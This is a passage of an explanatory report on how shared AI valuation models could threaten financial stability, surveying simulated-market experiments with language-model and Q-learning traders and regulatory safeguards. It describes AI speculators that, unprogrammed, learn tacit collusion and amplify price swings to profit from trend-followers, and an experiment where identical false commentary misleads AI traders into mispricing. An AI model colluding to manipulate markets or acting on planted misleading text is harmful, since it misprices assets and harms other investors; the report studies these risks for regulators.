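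Shared valuations can do harm even when the rules are good. So many insurers owned the same bonds when the downgrades came because the ratings had been too high for years. A shared valuation error determines how much of an asset firms have accumulated and how far its price can fall, while the rules determine how many firms have to sell in the same week. House estimates force nobody to sell, and their errors have so far faded.

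Danielsson also attributes the 2007 losses to funds running the same strategies and expects shared AI models to make such episodes more likely. But those funds seem to have reached similar positions on their own, so the 2007 losses are weak evidence for blaming a shared supplier. The trading experiment described earlier suggests that AI models from rival companies might also pick the same shares. If they do, using different suppliers would not prevent similar losses.

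Leverage made the 2007 losses far larger, but the 1987 crash shows that forced sales can happen without it. A rule that sells after losses has the same effect as debt, and its users may not realise they have taken on the risk. If an AI adviser automatically cut its clients' shareholdings after prices fell, clients who had never borrowed would trade like leveraged funds.

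## What experiments with AI traders show

Anyone who knew the formulas that portfolio insurers followed in 1987 could work out what they would sell, but nobody can calculate in advance how a language model will react to a falling price. Researchers have therefore put AI traders into simulated markets, where the researchers know what the asset is worth and can rerun the same events. Some of these markets were steadier than markets of people, while others produced runs and bubbles.

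### Private information and the crowd

Investors herd when they ignore what they know and copy other people's trades. In the Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a herding experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time, sees the price and the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with 32 AI traders and averaged the results over four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

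In one version of the experiment, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders do best by following their own signals. The AI traders did so in 61 percent of decisions and the professionals in 46 percent. The AI traders made the same trade regardless of their signal in 9 percent of decisions, compared with 19 percent for the professionals. When the AI traders did this, they always traded against the crowd.

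In the other version, the price reacts slowly to trades, so copying other traders can be profitable. In one round, the price was only 62 after four purchases and one sale. A model reasoned that the asset was worth 70 if its signal was good and 30 if it was bad, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. This ignored the evidence from the earlier trades. Under the rules of the experiment, a purchase is about 2.3 times as likely if the asset is worth 100 as if it is worth 0. Three more purchases than sales therefore make the odds about 11.5 to 1 that the asset is worth 100, for an expected value of 92. The trader's own signal moves this to 96 or 83, both above the price of 62, so it should buy either way. The AI traders followed their own signals in 97 percent of decisions in this version and never herded, though herding would have been profitable in 37 percent of them.

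The models thus avoided herding partly because they overlooked useful information. When Hansen and Lee told them exactly when copying would be profitable, they herded in 47 percent of decisions, and their average expected profit per decision rose from about 4 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A general instruction to act as a professional trader who maximises profits did not make them herd. In real markets nobody knows exactly when copying is profitable, but firms will try to tune their models to copy when it is.

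The 2026 version of Hansen and Lee's paper simulates prices over 100 trades. Herding made most of the simulated markets more accurate but a few much less accurate. When traders had been told when to herd, the final price was within 0.13 of the asset's value in at least three quarters of the markets, but it was 99.99 away in the worst one because a herd had formed on a wrong signal.

These results ease the worry that AI traders will copy one another, but they provide little evidence about the effects of shared valuations, because every trader's signal was independent. If 99 traders each follow an independent signal that is right 70 percent of the time, the majority will almost never be wrong. If they all follow one such signal from a shared model, all 99 will be wrong 30 percent of the time, even though none of them is copying another.

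One variation did produce a shared error. When Hansen and Lee reversed the usual colors, using red for good news and green for bad, the AI traders bought on bad news and sold on good news in a quarter of decisions. All the mistakes came from one of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model from the same company, traded as it had before the change.

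### Markets that stayed near fundamental value

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a classic experiment in which people reliably create bubbles. Traders start with cash and four shares and trade for 30 periods. Each period, a share pays an average dividend of 0.7 and cash earns 5 percent interest. The experimenters buy back each share for 14 at the end. A share's fundamental value, the value its future payments justify, is therefore 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout.

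In 19 markets with human traders, the average price was typically about 21 away from 14. In markets of 20 copies of one model, the gap was about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o and 5 for the older GPT-3.5. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, while Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before the price recovered. Henning and colleagues ran three markets that mixed all six models they tested. The price stayed close to 14 in two of them, and the third had a bubble, though a smaller one than people usually create.

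Ross and colleagues, whose panel experiment measured how similarly models trade, also simulated a 100-round market in which the fundamental value starts at 100, jumps to 120 a third of the way through, and drops to 90 after two thirds. Some traders buy and sell at random. The others are copies of one language model, and each is given the current price, recent prices, its own holdings and a noisy signal of fair value. The price rises or falls in proportion to net buying per trader.

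As AI traders replaced random ones, the average gap between price and fundamental value shrank steadily for all three models tested. With only AI traders, the gap was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that traded more in response to mispricing kept prices closer to value. Gemini ordered about 1.5 shares for each dollar of mispricing, compared with about 1.15 for Sonnet.

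The comparison favors the AI traders, since random trading is a low bar and the researchers gave them an estimate of fair value. Ross and colleagues also report that AI trading amplified the worst moments of instability even as it improved the average. Still, the result shows that acting alike isn't harmful in itself, because similar traders correct a mispricing faster when their information is roughly right.

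### The same false commentary for everyone

Ross and colleagues then changed what the traders read, giving every AI trader the same eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the commentary was mixed and harmless, all three models tracked fundamental value better than random traders did. In the hostile version, all eight pieces claimed that the fair value signal was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. A trader that fully accepted this would value a share worth 120 at between 92 and 96.

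Pricing errors grew with the proportion of AI traders. When AI traders made up the whole market, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. With harmless commentary, every order pushed the price towards fundamental value. With the false commentary, only 68 percent of Gemini's orders did so, 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's, which is worse than chance. When the fundamental value jumped, the models still rated the share as overpriced and sold it.

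This test comes closest of all the experiments to a shared valuation error, but it is an extreme case. Commentary is rarely unanimous, and because the text specified which estimate to use, the test measures how readily the models follow a confident source as well as how they judge value. It had no human traders for comparison, and people might also have sold after reading eight analysts in complete agreement. Each condition had only three runs, with one model at a time.

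A shared bias can also affect what models buy with little effect on their estimates. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models irrelevant pictures before asking them to choose between a safe and a risky asset. Cheerful pictures raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the models' stated odds that the risky asset was good. Checking the accuracy of a model's valuations would not catch this kind of bias.

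### Runs on a fund

The experiment of Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, is closer to the withdrawals that private credit funds face. A fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom must decide whether to withdraw now or stay. An investor who withdraws gets 1. Paying out 1 costs the fund 1.25 of its assets, because it has to sell in a hurry. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays gets

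2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ measures how well the fund's investments are doing. If nobody else withdraws, staying pays 2θ, so an investor should stay whenever θ is above 0.5. If the other 29 all withdraw, staying is better only when θ is above about 0.76. Between these values, a run and calm are both self-fulfilling, as in the loan sale model described earlier.

Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor. One used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions, records what each one earned and gradually favours the better ones. These programs trained for 500,000 rounds. The other was DeepSeek R1, a language model that the researchers queried separately for each of the 30 investors.

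The Q-learning investors coordinated well, all withdrawing when θ was below a certain level and all staying invested when it was above. The researchers then made θ the probability that the fund pays 2 and otherwise pays nothing. The average payoff was the same as before, but the investors now withdrew even when the fund was strong.

The cause is a learning trap known as the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Suppose θ is 0.8 and a program has learned that staying is worth 1.6. It gives each new result a weight of 10 percent, so one default lowers its estimate to 1.44, and five in a row lower it to 0.94. Withdrawing always pays 1, so the program withdraws and seldom tries staying again, which gives it little chance to correct its estimate. Five defaults in a row have a probability of about one in 3,000, but training is long enough for such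 runs to occur. A default also affects every program that stayed, so many lower their estimates at the same time, and their withdrawals make staying worse for the rest.

DeepSeek R1 calculated the average payoff and ignored the risk of default, as the theory recommends. All its copies withdrew when the fund was weak and stayed when it was strong. When the fund was in between, some withdrew and others stayed, though they had identical instructions and the researchers had set randomness to its minimum. Their written reasoning showed that they had different expectations of the other investors. Anand and colleagues argue in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) that this split is reasonable, since the theory allows two outcomes and the instructions gave no reason to prefer either.

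With a shared estimate, therefore, some of these investors ran and others stayed, whereas the theory predicts that either all run or all stay. When each copy instead received a slightly different private signal, the copies acted more alike and switched near the theoretical cutoff, a θ of about 0.57 with these numbers. This supports the earlier argument that small private differences can restore a single cutoff, but the evidence comes from only one language model and three runs.

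### Bubbles when different models meet

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in a market where forecasts determine prices. Each of six traders advises a pension fund and forecasts the next period's price, and the market price is

price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05.

The asset pays a dividend of 3 and the interest rate is 5 percent, so its fundamental value is 60. If everybody forecasts 60, the price is 60. Raising the average forecast by 1 raises the price by about 0.95, so optimistic forecasts largely come true. Traders earn more the closer their forecasts are to the market price, regardless of the asset's fundamental value. In the original experiment, people created bubbles in five of six markets.

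In markets of identical models, the results fell into groups by capability. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash forecast 60 or very close to it. Seven other models, many of them small or older, strayed from 60 without creating bubbles. Five models created bubbles, which pushed the price above 300 for at least three periods. One of them, Qwen3-14B, created a bubble every time with its step-by-step reasoning on and never with it off. Saxena and colleagues conclude that a model needs enough skill to extrapolate a trend before it can create a bubble, and that a still more skilled model calculates the value instead.

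More capable models do not necessarily prevent bubbles. When the researchers put six different models into one market, bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs, although only two of the six models created bubbles on their own. In 12 percent of the runs, prices were fairly calm for the first 25 periods before turning volatile and forming a bubble. The most capable models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, had stopped forecasting the fundamental value of 60, because the price went well above 655, roughly the highest it could have reached if they had kept doing so.

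The researchers tested this by placing one capable model, either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini, among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models first forecast 60, then switched to following the trend because forecasting 60 was losing them money. GPT-5 Mini blended the two approaches, and bubbles took longer to build. Gemini predicted the other traders' forecasts and earned 536 per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen traders in its market. Bubbles in that market rose and burst faster than in markets with only Qwen traders.

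Switching was sensible because accurate forecasts are high during a bubble. Valuation models that learn from recent sale prices have the same problem, and more accurate models will follow a boom more closely.

### Speculators who profit from trend-followers

Gemini profited from a bubble that other models had started. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two studies, conducted with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which AI speculators went further. In the first, Q-learning speculators with information about an asset's value learned to trade on it less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. When there was little random trading, they held back because the others would punish any speculator who traded too much. When there was a lot, they held back because a few bad results had taught them to avoid aggressive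 trading.

The second study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gave the speculators the ability to plan ahead. The market also included trend-followers, who buy after prices rise, and arbitrageurs with limited means to trade against mispricing. When the asset's fundamental value rose, the speculators bought together and pushed the price too high. They then sold to the trend-followers as the price came back down. The speculators never communicated, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

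These speculators had roughly accurate estimates of the asset's value and amplified the swing because doing so was profitable, so better valuations would not have stopped them. Their profits depended on other investors following the trend. A shared model could lead investors to do this if it extrapolates recent returns as strongly as the models in the forecasting research described earlier. Goldstein's evidence comes from simulated programs, and he does not report finding the same behaviour in real markets.

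### Why models vary in one experiment and err alike in another

| Experiment | Models | What the traders shared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | 2024 to early 2025 | Trading history | Each mostly followed its own signal |
| Ross and colleagues, harmless commentary | 2025 to 2026 | Commentary | All traded towards fundamental value |
| Ross and colleagues, false commentary | 2025 to 2026 | The same false commentary | Most orders of one model were wrong |
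| Anand and colleagues | 2025 | Facts about the fund | Split when the best choice depended on others |
| Saxena and colleagues, mixed market | 2025 | Price history | Bubbles in about half the runs |

Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Copies of one model disagreed when the best choice depended on what others would do, but agreed when there was a value to trade towards. In that second task, the false commentary led them to make the same mistake. Valuing a company loan is more like the second task, because the answer depends more on the borrower's accounts and market yields than on guesses about other lenders.

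Prompts matter as much. Hansen and Lee induced herding by adding instructions about when to herd, and Ross and colleagues induced selling by adding commentary. Two banks that write different instructions will get different valuations, but if both include the same analyst's note in their prompts, their valuations may move in the same direction.

Newer models calculate simple values more reliably, so their valuations on such tasks differ less and contain fewer errors. But they are also better at detecting what other traders are doing, which led the best models in Saxena and colleagues' mixed markets away from fundamental value.

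Traders' forecasts can differ and still share a common error. Saxena and colleagues split the squared forecast errors in their mixed market into the traders' disagreement with one another and the error of their average forecast. The error of the average made up 41 percent of the total, compared with about 17 percent for six traders with unrelated errors of equal size. By the formula for the error of an average, 41 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the traders' errors. This understates their shared mistake about value, because the researchers measured errors against the market price. If six traders all forecast 500 in a bubble and the price was close to 500, they would have almost no error by this measure, even though every forecast was more than 400 above the asset's value.

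Some shared errors may appear only in a crisis. At a 2026 Atlanta Fed conference session, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?*, the researcher Paul Kedrosky described simulations of seven thinly disguised historical market upheavals. The models mostly underreacted to the serious ones and overreacted to the trivial ones. He gave no figures, so this is only weak evidence that shared models might be slow to react to a crash.

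### What the experiments leave out

None of these traders had borrowed money that they might have to repay after a loss. In Ross and colleagues' market with only AI traders and no false commentary, prices were off by roughly 1 to 2 percent on average. With a leverage of 10, a firm that marks its assets down by even 2 percent has to sell 18 percent of them to restore its leverage. The experiments also leave out lenders who make margin calls and capital requirements, which led firms to make forced sales in 2008 when they marked down their assets. They therefore test how traders act on information, but not the feedback that makes a small error grow.

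The traders also had no real money. That probably matters little for how language models decide. When Hansen and Lee told their models that a unit of the experiment's currency was worth nothing, and then that it was worth a million pounds, the decisions barely changed. Real money matters more after a loss, when a fund can run out of cash or lose its investors.

Goldstein argues that results from AI experiments carry over to real markets unusually well, because AI agents don't know whether they are in a laboratory. This is reasonable for Q-learning programs, which see only numbers, but doubtful for language models. When Saxena and colleagues showed several of their language models only the instructions, o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 identified the experiment. Gemini sometimes used the price formula, which the instructions did not contain. Saxena and colleagues doubt that memory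 drove their findings, because none of the models knew how high prices rose in the bubbles with human traders, and none reproduced the human results exactly. Even so, a model that prices an asset correctly in a famous experiment may do worse with an unfamiliar loan.

The experiments also make valuation much easier than it is for private assets. Traders could calculate fair value by dividing a dividend by an interest rate, or read it off a signal. A lender valuing a loan to a software company has to judge whether the company will survive, and may wait years to find out.

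Finally, most valuers do not trade, whereas forecasts in Saxena and colleagues' market move the price automatically, by 0.95 for each 1 they rise or fall. If all six traders expect the last price change to repeat in each of the next two periods, any gap between the price and 60 eventually grows by about 80 percent per period. If the price moved by less than 0.5 for each 1, the same forecasting rule would produce swings that die out. An appraiser's estimate of a house may strongly affect its sale price, as the Zillow evidence suggests, while the value assigned to a loan that a bank will keep until repayment may not affect any price.

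## Safeguards for the models

Some safeguards apply to valuations before any firm trades on them. They are meant to make firms' errors less alike or to expose a common error before it spreads.

### Using different models

The obvious safeguard is for firms to use different models, because errors that differ partly cancel out. In the earlier example of 100 firms, each typically off by 1 percent, an error correlation of 0.5 left the average valuation off by 0.71 percent. Cutting the correlation to 0.3 lowers this only to √(0.3 + 0.7/100), or 0.55 percent. Halving the error from 0.71 percent would require a correlation of about 0.12.

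Even 0.3 may be out of reach. Suppose, following the three-part split that Ross and colleagues use, that a model's family accounts for 20 percent of the variance of its errors, shared information for 30 percent, and the model's own quirks for the rest. The correlation is then 0.5 within a family and 0.3 between families. Splitting the 100 firms equally among more providers, each with its own family of models, has these effects:

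| Providers | Average correlation | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.64% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.60% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.55% |

These shares are invented, and the experimental evidence is less encouraging, since models from rival companies already had a correlation of about 0.48. If sharing a model family adds almost nothing to the correlation, switching provider will barely reduce it. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, most of the resemblance across families came from the traders' identical starting portfolios, which led them to reach limits on cash or holdings at about the same time and react alike. Lenders with similar loans and the same benchmark yields are in a comparable position, so a lender may reduce the correlation more by using its own repayment records than by changing its AI supplier.

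Firms also have little reason to use a different model. Suppose all 100 firms use one model that is typically off by 1 percent, and a rival model with unrelated errors is typically off by 1.2 percent. A firm that switches makes its own valuations less accurate and lowers the typical error of the firms' average valuation only from 1.00 to 0.99 percent. If half the firms switched, that error would drop to 0.78 percent, but no firm gains much by switching first. Ross and colleagues call this a collective action problem and doubt that individual firms can solve it.

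A regulator could force some firms to switch models, but it would need to know how much accuracy the market would lose. Suppose the first model is typically off by 1 percent. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, moving half the firms to the second model reduces the error in their average valuation as long as the second model is typically off by less than about 1.3 percent. If the correlation is 0.8, the limit is 1.1 percent. Cecchetti and colleagues think that model uniformity may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework of bank regulation. Competition policy could encourage more suppliers, but they note that national or regional policies are hard to apply to a technology that crosses borders easily.

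A cheaper approach is for each firm to average the valuations of two models. If both are typically off by 1 percent and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 0.87 percent. This improves the firm's own accuracy, so it has a reason to do it voluntarily. The drawbacks are paying for a second subscription and having a blended figure that is harder to explain to an auditor. If every firm averages the same two models, they all share the same 0.87 percent error, a modest improvement on 1 percent. Requiring two models for large valuations would at least fit firms' incentives.

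### Reporting a range

Instead of valuing a loan at 98, a model could give a range of 94 to 102. This would warn users against reacting to a change of half a point, but only if the range reflects how wrong the model is likely to be. The easiest way to produce a range is to ask several models and report how far apart their answers are, but as shown earlier, this leaves out the error that the models share. If each model is typically off by 10 percent, the spread between them is about 7 percent when the correlation between their errors is 0.5 and about 4.5 percent when it is 0.8. The range would therefore narrow as models became more alike, even if none became more accurate. Asking one model several times is worse, because it measures only the randomness in that model's answers.

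An uncertainty range based on past errors, such as the gaps between old estimates and later sale prices, includes the error that models share. House sales provide plenty of data for this, but private loans rarely trade. In both markets, the range will be too narrow if the past data don't include a crash.

The accounts still need one figure, so somebody has to choose a point in the range. If 100 managers choose independently, small differences between their marks could help prevent the all-or-nothing selling that a shared estimate makes possible. But the slow write-downs of 2008 suggest that managers under pressure would all choose a figure near the top, which would replace the model's shared error with another one.

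Accounting boards are best placed to require valuation ranges. International rules already require something similar for Level 3 financial assets. If other reasonable assumptions would significantly change an asset's value, the firm must disclose the effect. Disclosure costs firms little, but it would not stop a lender from making a margin call if its contract refers to a single number.

### Checks by people and simpler models

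Human review works well when there is a right answer to look up. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) describes a bank that used generative AI to write credit reports. Drafting a preliminary proposal took 15 minutes instead of more than a day, but the tool extracted financial data with only about 80 percent accuracy. A reviewer can correct a wrong revenue figure by checking the borrower's accounts. No document contains the loan's correct value, so a reviewer who doubts a model's valuation can offer only another opinion.

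There is little direct evidence on whether professional valuers correct a model's estimate or drift towards it, but the indirect evidence points to drift. People in the Klingbeil experiment relied too heavily on AI advice, and house sellers in the Zillow study raised their asking prices when the estimate rose. Cecchetti and colleagues add that strong performance in good times can lead people to trust AI too much, so human checks may be weakest late in a boom. Suppose reviewers' own figures are right on average, but each reviewer moves only a quarter of the way from the model's figure to their own. A shared model error of 4 percent would then leave an average error of about 3 percent across 100 separate reviews.

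Valuers can avoid this by writing down their own valuation before they see the model's. One such comparison reveals little, because a valuer who is typically off by 10 percent will often disagree with an accurate model. Over 100 loans, however, the valuer's mistakes average out to about 1 percent if they are unrelated, so a model that is 5 percent too high on all of them stands out. A firm could do this on a random sample each quarter, though this would take some of the valuers' time. The check fails if the valuers have the same bias as the model, for example because everyone is too optimistic about software companies.

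Simpler models are another check. Freas and colleagues describe a large bank that built a machine-learning trading model and tested it against its existing non-AI model. The new model did not consistently do better, its training data did not represent live data, and its complexity made it harder to evaluate. The bank postponed it and kept the old one, which was possible only because the old one still worked. For a loan, a simple model can just discount the payments at a benchmark yield. That calculation cannot pick up a bias from a language model's training text, although it will repeat any mistake in the benchmark.

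The IIF, a trade association of large financial firms, argues that AI validators and comparisons with alternative models could be sufficient for checking models, particularly in lower-risk uses. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* warns of "correlated control failure", in which firms' checks fail together because they depend on the same few models.

AI checkers are useful for catching errors that only one model makes, but they are a poor defence against errors that models share. Suppose a model values a loan 10 percent too high, and a second model whose errors are typically as large checks it. If the two models' errors are unrelated, their estimates will differ by the full 10 percent on average. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the second model will on average be 5 percent too high itself, so the gap will be only 5 percent. If the correlation is 0.8, the gap will be 2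 percent, which a reviewer would probably ignore.

### Testing the models together

A supervisor who examines firms one at a time cannot detect an error they share. Suppose 100 firms each value the same 100 loans and are typically off by 5 percent, and the supervisor accepts anything below 6 percent. Every firm passes, and the inspection reports look the same whether the firms' errors are unrelated or come from one shared model. But the firms' average valuation of a loan is typically off by 0.5 percent if their errors are unrelated and by 5 percent if they all use the same model.

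Ross and colleagues argue that no current audit would detect this problem and call for audits of correlation across the whole population of models. They have not designed one for valuation, but it could follow their trading experiment. A supervisor would have every major valuation system value the same houses and loans, with firms using their usual instructions and data, and compare the results with later sale prices. This would measure the average error and the correlation between the systems' errors.

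The test would have to be fairly large. With 64 assets, the number of scenarios in the trading experiment, a measured correlation of 0.5 between two models is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.3 to 0.65, so a regulator could not tell whether a diversity policy had cut the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3. With 400 assets the range narrows to 0.42 to 0.57, but in practice the test would need more assets than that, because assets in the same market rise and fall together.

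The test should also use assets that sell after the models finish training, since a model may otherwise have memorized the price. Some assets should come from stressed markets, where Qiu and Han suspect that models become most alike. Others should come with the same misleading commentary, which was so damaging in the simulated markets. The supervisor would also have to keep the test secret, because suppliers could otherwise tune their models to it, which could make the models more alike.

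Supervisors are far from running such tests. The FSB warned in 2024 that common models and data could increase correlations in trading, lending and pricing. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reported a survey of authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Most collected data on AI adoption, but only a few had any data on market correlations. Some of those few authorities asked firms to rank herding against other risks, which measures how much firms worry about herding.

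According to A-Team Insight, the FSB recommends tracking how far firms rely on common data or pre-trained models. This takes few resources and would show where to look first. But it would make a market look diverse if firms used different models that made the same mistakes.

Testing would also require expertise that supervisors lack. Cecchetti and colleagues want supervisors to build their own AI systems where possible, because those who depend on commercial tools may have to rely on the industry's own account of its risks. The paper compares this with complex derivatives before 2008, which banks often understood far better than their supervisors did. Supervisors have tight budgets and compete with hedge funds for staff, so the paper recommends that European authorities pool their resources.

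### What current rules cover

The American rule on automated house valuations, which six federal agencies published in the Federal Register, is the most specific. Lenders must ensure confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, guard against conflicts of interest and test random samples. The National Association of Realtors' *Final rule on quality control standards for automated valuation models* explains that the agencies took these criteria from the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the 2008 crisis, and added one on fair housing.

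The rule addresses only each lender's own accuracy. Two lenders that use the same model and accept the same inflated house values could both comply. National Mortgage News' *Automated appraisal valuation rules finalized* reports that lenders may design their own procedures to suit their size and risk, which keeps costs down but makes the results hard to combine. With a standard format, the agencies could collect the random samples that lenders already have to test and calculate how closely the errors move together. They would have to account for how estimates influence sale prices, which makes a widely trusted model look more accurate than it is.

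Rules on technology suppliers address a different danger, that of service failures. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) strengthens requirements for managing technology and supplier risk, according to Funcas' *La IA entra en la agenda de la estabilidad financiera* (2026). Cecchetti and colleagues note that it aims at resilience and does not consider the systemic risks that suppliers create. Britain has a similar regime under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which lets the Treasury designate critical suppliers for oversight by financial regulators. Such rules make it less likely that an outage will leave a hundred firms without valuations, but they would not address a model that runs without interruption while undervaluing every software loan by 2 percent.

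The FSB published 12 voluntary practices for firms in October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them, and they cover areas such as data quality, performance testing, human oversight and management of outside suppliers. The supplier practice includes considering concentration in the supply chain, which is the closest the list comes to addressing errors shared across firms' models. A firm could follow that advice by arranging a backup supplier, but the backup's model might make the same mistakes.

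When the FSB (2026) opened the consultation, it reasoned that responsible adoption reduces risks to the financial system. That is true of many risks, but 100 responsible firms can each choose the most accurate model and end up with the same one. The FSB also stated that it did not intend the practices to influence which AI technology firms adopt, which rules out asking firms to use different models.

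The Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation* similarly objected that practices at individual institutions might not fully address herding and correlated behaviour, and suggested further system-wide analysis. It also proposed that firms keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, data sources and other components behind each use of AI. If supervisors could combine these lists, they would know which valuations rely on the same foundation model, but not whether those valuations are wrong.

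Cecchetti and colleagues suggest labelling financial products that use AI and testing whether firms understand the AI they use, much as supervisors already assess bank managers. These proposals have no legal force. The labels would help customers but show little about shared errors unless each label identified the model.

Their most ambitious idea is to make AI suppliers bear some of the losses from valuation errors. This would reward accuracy, and a supplier with a hundred clients would have more reason than any single client to worry about an error that affects them all. It could also introduce a new bias. If suppliers had to pay for valuations that were too high but not too low, they would all lower their estimates.

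Liability also requires clear law on who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes, and Cecchetti and colleagues say this does not yet exist. They warn that insurers might cover suppliers' liability and so concentrate the risk outside the traditional financial system. One faulty update could then produce claims from every client at once, and the insurer might have to sell assets to pay.

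## Safeguards for balance sheets and trading

Some shared errors will get past any check on the models, and the damage then depends on how much firms sell. In the running example, firms with leverage of 10 sell 9 percent of their assets after a 1 percent markdown, the loop gain is 0.45, and repeated selling turns an initial 1 percent fall into a total fall of 1.82 percent. If the firms sold half as much, the loop gain would be 0.225 and the total fall would be 1/(1 − 0.225), or 1.29 percent. The part caused by forced sales would shrink by nearly two thirds, from 0.82 to 0.29 percentage points.

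Halving the response helps more when buyers are scarce. If the price impact doubles to 0.10, halving the response lowers the multiplier from 10 to 1.82. Using more varied models helps by the same proportion whatever the price impact, and cutting the error correlation from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the typical loss by about 22 percent.

### Capital that banks can use up

A capital buffer is capital that a bank must have in normal times but may use up in a crisis. Regulators can also switch some buffers off. Suppose a bank has 10 of capital and 100 of assets, and its capital must be at least 10 percent of its assets. After a 1 percent loss, it has to sell 9 of assets to meet the requirement. If its regulator cuts the requirement to 8 percent, the bank can lose about 2.2 percent of its assets before it has to sell anything. The Bank of England could make a cut of that size, since its July *Financial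 Stability Report* (2026) kept the countercyclical buffer, the main one that regulators can switch off, at 2 percent.

Regulators first released this buffer on a large scale in 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Banks then lent more than they otherwise would have, especially those with the least spare capital, and this gain outweighed the lending lost while banks were building up the buffer. Banks were much more reluctant to use the buffers that regulators left in place, because using them triggers automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. The ECB (2021) found that euro area banks less than 3 percentage points above the level that triggers these limits lent less than banks with more room.

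This evidence is about lending, not sales of securities, and governments and central banks were supporting borrowers at the same time. *The Combined Effect of CCyB Release and Monetary Policy Easing* found that releasing the buffer while easing monetary policy lowered banks' lending rates by more than the two measures would have separately, so a buffer release alone might achieve less.

British regulators have concluded that capital buffers should be easier to release. The Bank of England wants to move towards a single buffer that regulators can release in a crisis. Financial News' *PRA proposes power to cut O-SII bank buffer rates to zero* (2026) describes a first step, which would let the bank regulator remove an extra buffer for large domestic banks. Banks would then have several years to rebuild it, with 12 months' notice of each stage. If they expected to need the capital back within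 months, they might sell assets anyway.

The Bank of England also proposes to lower large banks' main capital requirements by about half a percentage point in normal times, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). That would help prevent forced sales only if banks kept the capital. If they paid it out as dividends, they would be as close to having to sell assets as before, with less capital to absorb losses.

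Buffers for banks don't protect funds, but funds can hold their own buffers. In September 2022, British funds that helped pension schemes buy government bonds (gilts) with borrowed money had to sell gilts as prices fell, which lowered prices further. Regulators later told these funds to hold enough cash and collateral to survive a rise in gilt yields of 2.5 percentage points. The gilt market coped when conflict in the Middle East shook it in 2026, and the Bank of England attributed this partly to the funds' extra resilience. Hedge funds that were cutting their leverage still amplified the price moves. According to the Bank's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, similar selling contributed to a rise in French yields later that year.

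### Counting only part of each gain and loss

Capital rules can also leave out some unrealised gains and losses. Suppose a rule counts only half of each change in value, both in a firm's capital and in its assets. After a 1 percent fall, the firm in the example has counted capital of 9.5 and counted assets of 99.5. At a leverage of 10 it may hold 95, so it sells 4.5 instead of 9. Halving the sales in this way lowers the multiplier to 1.29.

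The rule has to cover gains as well as losses. In the earlier example, two price rises of 1 percent led the firm to expand its holdings from 100 to 121. If the rule left out half of each gain, the firm would expand to only about 111. It would have about 12 of capital, of which its regulator would count 11, and the uncounted part would help absorb losses in the next fall. A rule that left out only losses would allow the full expansion in the boom and then hide losses in the bust.

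The best evidence that such filters reduce forced selling is Khan's finding that risk to the banking system rose when fair value swings counted towards American banks' capital and fell when regulators excluded them. But filters also weakened banks' incentive to repair their finances after 2008, and they kept Silicon Valley Bank's losses out of its capital until depositors ran. As a compromise, regulators could have counted half of the bank's unrecorded loss, which was nearly as large as its equity. That would have cut its counted capital by nearly half in 2022, before the panic.

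The European Union tried a temporary filter that let banks exclude from their capital all the unrealised gains and losses on government bonds that had built up since the end of 2019. The share they could exclude fell to 70 percent in 2021 and 40 percent in 2022. Phasing out a filter gives banks time to raise capital and a deadline for doing so. But this filter was optional, so a bank had no reason to use it while its bonds were showing gains. A compulsory filter would exclude gains as well as losses.

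Suspending marks goes further than a filter because it hides the lower value from the public as well as excluding it from capital calculations. It also lets investors leave a fund at the old price.

### Steadier margins

Filters don't bind private lenders, who can still demand more collateral. During the market turmoil of March 2020, initial margin, the deposit that traders must post against possible future losses, rose by about $300 billion worldwide. Traders also had to cover losses they had already made.

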